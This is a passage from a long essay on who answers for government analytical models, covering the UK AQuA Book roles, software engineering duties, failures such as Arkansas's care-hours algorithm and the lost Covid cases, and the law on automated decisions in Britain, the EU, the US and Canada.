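A team or committee can fill any of these roles, but one person, such as the chair, is accountable overall for each. This is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, because a parliament investigating a failure would have four people to call. One person may take several roles on a quick or simple job, but nobody may be both modeller and assurer, because modellers who have misunderstood the question will test their work against the same misunderstanding. A colleague can assure a simple calculation, while a complex and risky model may need an outside audit.

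The book uses "shall" for a duty that always applies and "should" for one that a department can depart from if it explains why. The assurer shall report errors, the modeller shall describe limitations and the approver shall review the evidence. The book doesn't use "shall" for any of the commissioner's duties at the four stages. This leniency is strange, given that customers misused the rail model.

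A companion standard, the UK Government's *GovS 010* (2025), sets out who answers to whom. The modeller and the assurer answer to the commissioner, who answers to a named superior. At the top, the department's accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, answers to Parliament.

The assurer reports to the person who wants the result, which is a weakness. Reviewers in the rail competition identified serious risks, but Laidlaw found that the pressure to finish on time had overridden their concerns. The AQuA Book provides a second route by having the assurer report to an approver, but the standard has no approver role. Macpherson had also wanted analysts with strong concerns to be able to go to a senior person outside the project.

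Macpherson wanted a single owner to vouch for both the quality of a model and the way officials used it, but that person has also become harder to identify. In the AQuA Book, the approver vouches for the checks, while the commissioner accepts the analysis and uses it. If a sound model is misused, the approver can reply that the checks were in order, so questions should go to the commissioner. This is another reason to make the commissioner's duties compulsory.

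The book gives examples of good practice rather than evidence that departments with these roles make fewer errors. In one example, the Department for Education miscalculated school funding for 2024–25 and its checks missed the mistake, even though it had developed a framework that others use to rate their own quality assurance. The department investigated openly and commissioned an independent review, which praised the team for taking responsibility.

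### Logs, suppliers and black boxes

Modellers working to the AQuA Book keep separate logs of assumptions, decisions and data. Each entry in the assumptions log describes an assumption and gives estimates of its reliability and its effect on the result. The assumptions and decisions logs both record when and why each assumption or decision was made, who made it and who signed it off.

Such logs would make a dispute like the one over the Omicron scenarios easier to settle. An entry would show whether a modeller or an official chose to assume that Omicron was as severe as Delta, and who agreed. Having two names also helps when staff move on. But the log cannot show whether the person who signed understood the assumption, and a modeller may not think to list an assumption that everyone in the field shares.

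Departments often buy analysis from companies or universities. The supplier may act only as modeller, or also as assurer and approver, but the department remains accountable for meeting the book's requirements. If the supplier checks and approves its own work, the department is accountable for checks it has not seen. To answer for them honestly, it needs at least one person who can judge whether they were rigorous.

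The second edition adds guidance on black-box models, whose inner workings are hidden or hard to understand. Some are too complex to follow easily, as with much machine learning, and others belong to a supplier that keeps them secret. Before anyone builds such a model, the commissioner and the modeller should discuss whether it suits the problem. The modeller should test it on data held back from its training, consider adding automatic checks for unexpected behaviour, and plan when to retrain it. The approver signs to confirm that the team has dealt with all the risks and ethical questions.

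This gives the approver a heavy responsibility. A sceptical approver can ask to see the formula behind an ordinary model, but has only test results and the word of specialists when the model is a black box, and could then become the kind of crumple zone that Elish describes. An approver can reasonably sign for things a person can know, such as which tests the team ran, how often the model failed them and who will monitor it after launch, but can't reasonably promise that all risks have been addressed, because no one can know that.

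When a large model serves several groups of users, each group may assume another has checked the part it relies on. The book suggests a steering group with a senior member from each group of users, chaired by the senior officer whose team develops the model. Different modellers and assurers can look after different modules, but somebody must also check that the modules work together. The modeller has to tell every group what the model is for, because the more users a model has, the more likely one of them is to apply it to something else.

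### What the software engineer should do

None of the AQuA Book's four roles belongs to a software engineer. Macpherson's review distinguished the developers who build a model from the users who run it, but the AQuA Book combines them in the role of analyst. It requires the modeller to follow good coding practice and the assurer to review the code. That is enough when the modeller wrote the program alone. But the engineer who connects a fraud model to live benefit claims may never have met the commissioner, and a mistake in that connection can change thousands of decisions.

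For code, the AQuA Book refers readers to the Government Analysis Function's *Quality assurance of code for analysis and research*, known as the Duck Book. Its *Principles* chapter puts reproducibility first, because other checks are of little use if a team can't run the same analysis on the same data and get the same result. Next, the team must be able to state at any time who made each decision, when, and on what evidence. Independent review builds on these two requirements. For high-risk work, the chapter also suggests dual running, in which a team carries out the analysis by two separate routes and compares the results.

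The Duck Book explains how to write good code, but it doesn't create a separate post for an engineer. The Government Analysis Function's *Reproducible Analytical Pipelines (RAP) strategy* comes closer, as it envisages research software engineers, who specialise in code for analysis, working inside analytical teams, and managers who treat an analysis as a software product. A department with such staff should give them their own duties. Five follow from the guidance and from the failures described below.

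The engineer's most basic duty is to write tests that run whenever somebody changes the code. In the simplest epidemic model, the susceptible, infectious and recovered groups must add up to the whole population on every simulated day. If the transmission rate β is zero, there should be no new infections. If either test fails, the code is wrong, but both will pass even if the modeller has set β too high. The engineer can therefore answer for verification, the check that a program meets its specification, while the modeller and the commissioner remain responsible for validation, the check that the model suits its intended use.

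The engineer should also keep the code under version control, a system that records every change, who made it and when. This record makes it possible to confirm that the version in use is the one the assurer checked.

Data need checks whenever they move between systems. If a laboratory sends 10,000 records and the database receives 9,000, the program should stop and alert a named person. It should do the same when a value is impossible, such as a negative age.

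For each run that informs a decision, the engineer should save the code version, the data, the settings and the random seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random draws in a simulation). Someone else can then repeat the run years later.

Finally, the engineer should make the model's limits hard to ignore, because people easily forget a sentence in a manual. The modeller has to supply those limits. The rail model could have printed "constant prices" beside every figure. The AQuA Book suggests giving some models a "sunset date", after which nobody should use them, and an engineer can block the program from running after that date. An engineer who sees officials using a model outside its limits also needs somebody to tell. The approver is the obvious person, because the commissioner may be the one misusing the model.

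### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled and elderly people at home under Medicaid, the American public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm to set each person's hours of care, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. Federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

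InterRAI, a non-profit coalition of health researchers, designed the algorithm that Arkansas used to set hours of home care, and an outside software company implemented it for the state. The algorithm uses about 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments, such as fever or the use of a ventilator, to sort people into categories, each with a set number of hours. It fills about 20 printed pages, according to the press investigation *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018). One woman with cerebral palsy saw her care fall from 56 hours a week to 32. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for the claimants, told the radio station KHOZ that about half of the people in the programme lost hours (*Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*).

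Some of the cuts were the intended result of the formula, but others were mistakes. The investigation reported that the software company had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems and had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly. The cerebral palsy error produced incorrect results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours.

The company neglected two of the engineer's duties, version control and testing. Version control would have shown which variant was running, if someone had compared it with the one the state had chosen. A test would have caught the other error. An engineer could have made up a patient with cerebral palsy, worked out the right category by hand from the 20 pages and compared it with the program's answer. The department, as commissioner, should have had an independent assurer do the same before the first letter went out. In AQuA terms, the department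 remained accountable for the company's work.

The nurses who assessed people had no power to change a result, even when they could see it was absurd, so errors in the code directly affected how many hours of care people received. A federal official told the state in 2018 that nurses may not use discretion in allocating hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

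Seven beneficiaries sued the state in January 2017. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred it from using the formula because it had not given adequate public notice before adopting the rules. The ruling was procedural and did not decide who was responsible for the faulty code. The state moved to another system, which found 30 per cent of the people in the programme ineligible for any care, according to the claimants' side in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. In a later lawsuit, plaintiffs sought damages from officials personally, but the case concerned the handling of these cuts rather than the coding errors of 2016.

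### The lost Covid cases

Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, Public Health England, then the agency that counted coronavirus infections, left 15,841 positive tests out of its daily figures. The results had arrived as plain text files, which can be any length, but the agency loaded them into templates in an old Excel format that holds only 65,536 rows. As infections rose, the files exceeded that limit and the extra rows were lost. The infected people still received their results, but contact tracers did not receive their details, so the tracers could not warn the people those infected had met.

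Two economists, Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber, compared areas that had lost many cases with areas that had lost few, and estimated later that year that the fault had led to more than 125,000 extra infections and over 1,500 extra deaths. The estimate assumes that the areas which lost more cases were not already heading for larger outbreaks, which the economists tested but could not prove.

The spreadsheet's output went into the national case count, which modellers used to estimate how fast the epidemic was growing. Although the spreadsheet was not a predictive model, its incomplete figures would have made a model show slower growth, and checking the model's equations would not have revealed why.

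A check comparing the number of results the agency's software received with the number it passed on would have revealed the fault on the first day. Adding this check was an engineer's job, and the AQuA roles make it easy to overlook because moving a file hardly seems like analysis. Senior leaders were also responsible. Under the book's guidance, they should fund new tools when old ones put quality at risk, but somebody senior had allowed a national epidemic service to depend on a file format that Microsoft had replaced in 2007.

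### The dispute over Imperial's code

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the epidemic. The report became the best-known modelling behind the first lockdown. Outsiders could not see the model's code. Ferguson said on Twitter that it was "thousands of lines of undocumented C", a programming language, and that he had written it more than 13 years earlier to study influenza.

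Imperial released a tidied version of the model's code in late April, after outside software engineers had helped to rework it. Critics, some of them professional programmers, called it unreliable, pointing out that two runs with the same random seed could give different results, which should not happen. The team replied that the faults were small and that the model's conclusions were based on averages over many runs.

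Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, settled part of the dispute by rerunning the analysis that spring. Most of his numbers were within 5 per cent of those in the report. The critics were right about the state of the code, but his results showed that they were wrong to infer that it accounted for the published figures.

Reproducing a result does not show that it is right. In 2021 Wouter Edeling and colleagues varied the inputs of the same program. They found that 19 of its 940 parameters mattered most, and that the program could amplify uncertainty about these by up to 300 per cent in its output. In March 2020, a minister who wanted to know how far to trust the projection needed this analysis more than tidy code.

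The duties missed here were documentation, testing and an early independent check. These duties fell to the modellers because the academic team had no engineer of its own, and the modellers' profession rewards new findings more than maintained software. The government was also at fault, because much of the academic work reached ministers without a formal commission, even though the first AQuA Book had been in force for five years. It was therefore unclear which official should have insisted on a review of the code. An official who relies on uncommissioned work ought to take on the commissioner's duties from that moment. In an emergency, this could mean accepting the analysis with a written statement of the checks there was no time to make. The AQuA Book already requires such a statement.

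### When every manual step counts as a delay

A German consortium has built the kind of system that the critics of Imperial's code might have wanted. In *A full software stack for epidemic disease management*, Gilg, Jadebeck and colleagues (2026) describe a platform that collects public health data daily, fits an epidemic model to them, simulates the effects of different measures and displays the results on a website. The model divides Germany into 400 districts, each with six age groups and three levels of immunity. The consortium developed the platform with four local health authorities.

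During the pandemic, experts ran models, wrote reports and passed on results largely by hand. Gilg and colleagues consider each manual step a source of avoidable delay. One of their design requirements is that everything from data collection to publication runs "without manual intervention". In a trial in early 2025, the daily run simulated 33 scenarios, which took about 197 minutes on ordinary servers and six to seven minutes on one supercomputer node.

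The platform performs several of the engineer's duties well. It keeps the inputs, random seeds and software versions behind every published scenario, so anyone with access can trace a result to its origin. It also automatically checks whether its statistical estimates have converged. The English fault would have been much less likely with a database instead of spreadsheet templates.

But the published design has no step where a person approves a result before it appears. Its user roles determine who may log in, upload data or start a simulation. Project staff manage the health authorities' IT staff, who manage the local public health experts. A single expert can ask a question, choose the settings and read the answer, acting as both commissioner and modeller. No role corresponds to the assurer or the approver.

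This matters because the platform also makes a recommendation. Along with the ordinary scenarios, it calculates an "optimal" schedule of measures. Each measure l has a strength ψ_l between 0 (not in use) and 1 (fully in force), and the program looks for the schedule that makes

∫ Σ ψ_l(t) dt

as small as possible while infections never exceed a fixed limit, I_max. In words, it adds up the strength of all measures over time and finds the smallest total that keeps the epidemic under the limit. The sum gives each measure the same weight. If the list included both masks and remote work, a week of full mask-wearing would count as exactly as burdensome as a week of full remote work. Few ministers would agree, and the choice of I_max is just as political. Under the AQuA scheme both would be entries in a log with a commissioner's name beside them.

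The consortium tested the website on five users from the health authorities, who gave it 83.5 out of 100 for ease of use but were lukewarm about recommending it to other authorities. The test did not measure whether users would notice a wrong result, and five people would have been too few to find out. An easy-to-use display could even make users less likely to suspect an error.

Gilg and colleagues are right about copying data by hand between programs. The Duck Book also warns that this invites mistakes, and an engineer should automate it wherever possible. But removing the step where someone decides whether a result makes sense saves very little time. The platform's data change once a day, so if a modeller on duty spent half an hour looking at the new results before they went public, the delay would be about 2 per cent of the day.

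A local expert exploring possibilities can run simulations without a signature, but a result for a minister or the public should have a named approver. The software could enforce this by withholding the result until that person signs.

### Schemes in other countries

Other countries have parts of the British scheme. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve told banks to have their models validated by people independent of those who develop and use them, and to define who owns each model. The reasoning resembles Macpherson's, but the guidance did not apply to public authorities.

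Canada's directive on automated decision-making, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal decisions about individuals. It makes the senior official in charge of a programme responsible for assessing a system's impact before launch, and it requires outside review and more human involvement as the possible harm increases. The AQuA Book, by contrast, gives that official duties only as a commissioner of analysis. The directive does not cover an epidemic projection that informs a minister, and it gives less guidance than the AQuA Book on how modellers and their checkers should divide the work.

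Modellers have also proposed principles for their own work. Aldana, Barak Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Social Systems*, agreed on six at a workshop in Mexico, including stating a model's aims, communicating uncertainty and sharing code. They ask modellers to consider who might misuse a model and whom it might harm, a question the AQuA Book mostly leaves to ethics committees. They offer the principles as gentle suggestions, and modellers are not held accountable for ignoring them.

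The table below gives a fuller division of duties. It takes four of the roles from the AQuA Book, but makes the commissioner's duties firm requirements, and adds the software engineer and the deciding official.

| Role | Before the work starts | While the model is being built and run | When the results are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Defines the question, sets the balance between errors and signs the specification | Agrees to changes in method and signs for policy assumptions | Accepts the analysis and keeps its use within the stated limits |
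| Modeller | Proposes the method and explains which choices could change the decision | Tests the analysis and logs assumptions and decisions | States the limits and the uncertainty |
| Software engineer | Plans the tests, data checks and version control | Verifies the code, reconciles the data and saves what is needed to repeat each run | Keeps the approved version running and warns the approver of use outside the limits |
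| Assurer | Checks that the plan allows for independent review | Reviews the tests, code and data, and reports errors | Tells the approver what was checked and what was not |
| Approver | Secures a qualified assurer and enough time | Hears concerns that the commissioner has not resolved | Signs for the checks, or refuses |
| Deciding official | Tells the commissioner what the decision is and which options are open | Leaves the results to the modeller | Reads the limits, weighs what the model omits and gives reasons for the decision |

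## Who answers for the decision in law

A person who challenges a government decision in court normally sues the public authority that has the legal power to make it, regardless of who built the model. In 2023 an applicant for a Canadian work permit argued that the decision in their case had been made by Chinook, software that immigration officers use to process applications in bulk. The Federal Court found that a visa officer had made the decision, and then considered whether the decision was reasonable.

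In a lawsuit, this rule solves the problem of many hands, because the claimant does not have to find out who chose the threshold or wrote the code. But it also lets an authority claim a decision as its own when no official gave the case any real thought. Two older rules of public law, against delegation and against fettering discretion, limit an authority's ability to do this.

### Delegation and fettered discretion

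If a statute gives a power to a particular person or body, they may not delegate it unless the statute allows them to. English judges have relaxed this rule for ministers since the *Carltona* case (1943). An official may decide in the minister's name, because the minister answers to Parliament for choosing suitable officials and for what they do.

It is unsettled whether a minister can rely on *Carltona* when software makes the decision. Parliament has sometimes removed the doubt. For example, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions as long as an official is responsible for its operation.

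Australian judges have taken the opposite view, holding that an automated output was not a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), a tax official used a computer template to send a taxpayer a letter that appeared to settle his debt, including interest. When the tax office later demanded the interest, the taxpayer relied on the letter. Most of the judges held that he could not, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching a decision. On this reasoning, an authority can avoid being bound by a promise in a letter that its own software generated.

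An official can also let someone else exercise a power that the law gives to the official. In 1970 an English judge cancelled a planning minister's refusal to allow gravel extraction on farmland, because the minister had a policy of refusing whenever the minister of agriculture objected. In effect, the minister of agriculture had made a decision that belonged to the planning minister. Lawyers call this fettering discretion. An authority may adopt a policy, but it must stay willing to depart from it when a case calls for that.

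The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, raises the same concern about officials who habitually follow a model's output, but doesn't say how much reliance is too much. How often officials agree with a model doesn't show whether they rely on it too much, because an official who agrees 99 times in 100 may have thought about every case and found the model right. The office's instructions are better evidence. If staff must open a file on every claim that scores above 0.8, a reviewer still decides what happens to the family, but no one makes that decision if staff must demand repayment whenever a claim scores that high.

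A model can make a decision unlawful even when the official keeps an open mind. Officials must consider every factor the law makes relevant and ignore irrelevant ones. In the Law Commission's example, an official deciding on a spousal visa must consider the couple's relationship and ignore the applicant's hair colour. A claimant can ask a human official which facts counted. But if the official relied on an opaque model that gave weight to something irrelevant, that error becomes part of the official's decision, and both the official and the claimant may be unable to detect it.

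### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Data protection law gives people extra rights when no human plays a real part in a decision about them. Article 22 of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, used to prohibit such decisions, with narrow exceptions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

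Article 22A concerns significant decisions, meaning those that have a legal effect on a person or affect them to a similar degree. Refusing a benefit is one. Such a decision is "based solely on automated processing" if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Article 22C then requires the authority to

- give the person information about the decision,
- let them make representations,
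- let them obtain human intervention, and
- let them contest the decision.

Article 22B adds restrictions for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Unless the person has given explicit consent, a public authority will usually need both a law that requires or authorises the decision and a substantial public interest.

None of these safeguards applies if a person was meaningfully involved, however strongly the model influenced the result. The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It requires only that anyone judging this consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that state whether particular arrangements count as meaningful involvement.

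Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, published a fuller test of meaningful human involvement in draft in March 2026. Under *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the result. The review has to take place in every case, before the decision takes effect. An office that checks only a sample is therefore not meaningfully involved in the other cases, and designing the system does not count as involvement in any of them. The draft is to inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as "forthcoming".

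The Dutch reviewers would probably have failed this test because they saw only a score. The fraud labels would then have been solely automated decisions under the British rules, and each family could have demanded that a properly equipped official review its case.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar view of nominal reviewers in September 2026. Crick (2026) reports in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee wants a reviewer informed and independent enough to reach their own view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, the chief scientific adviser at a British government department, writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

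The articles give authorities a reason to overstate human involvement. An office that describes a hurried signature as meaningful involvement avoids all four duties in Article 22C, and the person affected may never learn that a model contributed to the decision. In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to record how the reviewer was involved, so a court would at least have a record to examine.

Police and intelligence services work under looser versions of the rules. For the police, only adverse decisions count as significant. The police can also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if a person then reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would not count as automated if an officer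 could have intervened but never looked at it.

### What an official has to find out

Article 22C does not apply to most government models, because they advise an official who takes some part in the decision. The legal scholar Samiul Huq argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) that an older duty fills part of this gap. The duty comes from the House of Lords' 1976 decision in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*.

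Tameside council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools. After an election the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, and so had to select pupils before term began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary concluded that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

The judges ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

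Huq applies both parts of this test to models. An official who relies materially on a recommendation should inquire into the tool as well as the case. She needs to know whether the tool's output is relevant to the question she must decide under the statute, and how often it is wrong. How thoroughly she must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the tool.

The Dutch scorecard would have failed on the first point because it predicted reviewers' verdicts, not fraud. The rail model failed in the same way when officials used it to set the size of loans.

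An official who asks how often a tool errs needs to say which errors she means. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, imagines a program that looks for pictures of suns in a set of 14 suns and nine lightning bolts. It picks out four suns and three lightning bolts, and misses the other ten suns.

| Measure | What it tells the official | Result |
|---|---|---|
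| Sensitivity | Share of all suns that the program found | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Specificity | Share of all lightning bolts that it correctly rejected | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Precision | Share of the shapes it picked out that were suns | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Negative predictive value | Share of the shapes it rejected that were not suns | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Accuracy | Share of all 23 shapes that it classified correctly | 10 of 23 (43%) |

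An official about to accuse a flagged family needs to know the model's precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent. In the earlier example of 10,000 benefit claims, a threshold of 0.20 flagged 1,000 claims, of which 600 were honest. The model's accuracy was still 86.5 per cent, because most of the claims it did not flag were honest. An official who knew only the accuracy could easily think that a flag was strong evidence of fraud, even though most flagged claims were honest.

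The *Tameside* duty is limited. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that the authority decides which inquiries to make. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiry would have been sensible.

Paul Craig, a leading scholar of English administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough. He argues that the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that judges review the decision more closely when AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate. What a rational official needs to know depends on the circumstances, so if she relies heavily on a tool, it may be irrational to decide without knowing how reliable the tool is.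 She must then inquire further, but the threshold for judges to intervene stays the same.

Huq's view that the duty adapts to its setting has some support. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case suggesting that, before some decisions to detain migrants, the home secretary must inquire more thoroughly than lawyers had thought. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal went some way toward requiring inquiry into the tool itself, though under a different law. South Wales Police had used facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court held that the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data did not excuse the police from their statutory duty to consider equality.

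The difference between Craig and Huq matters most when an authority inquired only a little. An office that never asked about errors could lose under either approach. But if it read the supplier's test results and didn't check them on its own claimants, the outcome may depend on how closely the judge reviews the decision. A judge who asks whether any reasonable authority could have stopped there will often say yes, while a judge reviewing closely would ask whether the tests were good enough for what the families stood to lose. Craig is right that the second question protects the families better. Answering it would also require judges to assess statistical evidence, which they seldom do in this kind of case.

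Unlike Articles 22A to 22D, *Tameside* applies even when no personal data is involved, so it also covers a minister who closes schools based on an epidemic projection. But judges have been reluctant to intervene in such decisions. In *Dolan* (2020), the Court of Appeal rejected a challenge to England's first lockdown and treated the balance between public health and other interests as a political judgement, for which ministers answer to Parliament. A minister who acts on a scenario is more likely to have to explain the decision to a parliamentary committee or a public inquiry than to a judge.

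### Proposals to change the law

Courts have heard few of these arguments. The Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state* warns that automated decision-making may develop unlawfully for lack of judicial scrutiny. It reports that the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in government decision-making by 2025.

The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions by public bodies, with varying degrees of human input. The programme describes a coherent legal framework as "the most significant current challenge in public law" and says that judicial review is not well suited to examining these decisions. It is still unclear, for example, whether a public body may lawfully give a particular statutory task to an automated system. The project will first identify important systems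 across government and the legal barriers they face. It may then recommend a general framework, separate laws for particular departments, or only a guide to good practice.

New Zealand's justice minister asked for a similar review in April 2026. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) explains that the minister did so because each agency has tended to work out the legal risks on its own. This leads to inconsistent practice, exposes the government to lawsuits, and makes some agencies too cautious to use the tools. The commission expected to start the review around the middle of the year.

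Both reviews aim to help governments automate lawfully and to protect the people affected. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives more weight to protection. It calls for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

### The European Union

The EU's highest court has refused to let everyone involved in a chain of decisions pass responsibility to someone else. In the *SCHUFA* case, decided in December 2023, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score. It gave her only general information and said it merely advised lenders, who made the decisions.

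The court held that the agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would owe the applicant no explanation if only the lender had made a decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The agency was therefore covered by the EU's own Article 22, which still prohibits such decisions, with exceptions.

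The ruling affects public authorities that buy scores or calculate their own. Later the same month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to an algorithm that the national employment service had developed to sort jobseekers by their prospects. Counsellors were to make the final decision on each jobseeker, but the judges held that this did not settle the matter. They sent the case back for a lower court to establish how far the score would determine the counsellors' choices.

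British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but do not have to follow it. The EU court considered how heavily the final decision relied on the score, whereas the test under Article 22A is what the human did. A British official who studies a file and then follows the score has probably been meaningfully involved, even if the score determined the result.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system. The Act's main requirements apply to a list of high-risk uses, which includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits and several uses in policing, migration and the courts. A tool with a listed use can be exempt if it performs only a narrow preparatory task and does not profile people. The list does not include epidemic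 projections.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Public authorities must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most such systems.

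A deployer becomes a provider if it substantially changes a high-risk system or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. A welfare office that bought a program to forecast its workload and then used it to pick families for investigation would take on all the provider's duties. The British rail competition shows why this is sensible, because the officials who gave that model a new purpose were the only people who could have known it needed new checks.

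These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt high-risk systems they already had. Until the duties apply, a claimant in the EU must rely mainly on data protection law, equality law and national administrative law.

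Even then, the AI Act will not give injured people a right to compensation. They can complain to a national regulator, which can fine a provider or deployer, but each country decides whether its regulator can fine public authorities.

### The United States and Canada

American challenges to government models usually rely on the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedure before the state takes away liberty or property. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the Wisconsin judge had read a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that classified him as likely to reoffend. The company treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy, and that a score based on groups of offenders denied him an individual sentence.

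The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It noted that the program used public records and his own answers, and that the score had not been the only factor in the sentence. But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and it required reports that contain a score to warn judges of its weaknesses. One justice, Shirley Abrahamson, observed that the company was routinely asked how the program worked and that "few answers were available".

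The ruling depends on the judge acting as an independent check, but it provides no way to find out whether the judge did. A judge meets the requirement by saying that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and nobody can test whether he is right. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Federal agencies have their own rules, set out in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 to replace one from the previous administration. The memorandum classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and offer those affected a human review or an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the systems, although an agency's chief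 AI officer can grant waivers.

The memorandum instructs agencies but does not itself give individuals a right to sue. A person harmed by a federal decision can ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, but cannot get damages under that law. The memorandum does not cover state governments, which run the welfare programmes where several of the worst failures occurred.

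Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers more, because it includes systems that only support an official's decision as well as those that replace it. The government last revised it in June 2025 and gave departments until June 2026 to bring existing systems in line with the new requirements. Departments answer a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels. A system at the lower two levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two.

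This arrangement avoids a weakness of the British rules, because a department cannot escape the directive by adding a reviewer. But the directive is also an internal government instruction. A department that ignores it faces consequences from the Treasury Board, which manages the federal administration, while the person affected has to persuade a court that the decision was unreasonable or the procedure unfair.

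### When modellers and advisers are liable

Courts rarely punish modellers for being wrong. Many scientists remember one trial as an exception. It followed the earthquake that killed more than 300 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila on 6 April 2009. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and on 31 March the national civil protection agency brought experts from its major risks commission to the city. Three and a half years later, a judge convicted six scientists and engineers and one senior official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

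Prosecutors accused the seven of assessing the risk superficially and giving residents false reassurance. They accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, though news reports often said that the court had convicted the seven for failing to predict it. Before the meeting, De Bernardinis, a hydraulic engineer and the agency's deputy head, had told a television interviewer that the tremors were favourable because they released energy, a claim that was scientifically wrong. He also agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that people should relax with a glass of wine. Relatives testified that family members who used to go outdoors after a tremor stayed indoors on the night of the earthquake because of what they had heard.

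In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which it suspended. The judges attributed the false reassurance to De Bernardinis's interview, not to the experts' discussion. Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals and the reduced sentence a year later.

The appeal judgment puts responsibility on the person who explained the science to the public and got it wrong. This seems right but incomplete, because he may not have devised the message alone. Investigators had recorded a phone call in which the agency's head, Guido Bertolaso, described the planned meeting as a media operation to calm the public. A court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial. Experts who join such a meeting can protect themselves and the public by putting their own assessment in writing before anyone else summarises it.

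American law also bars negligence claims over policy choices that it leaves to an agency's discretion, which can block civil claims over forecasts. In 1980 a storm off New England drowned lobstermen who had sailed after a mild forecast. The US weather service had left a broken buoy unrepaired, and a trial judge awarded the families $1.25 million. An appeal court overturned the award in 1986 because how much to spend on maintaining buoys was such a policy choice. An epidemic modeller working for a federal agency could expect similar protection.

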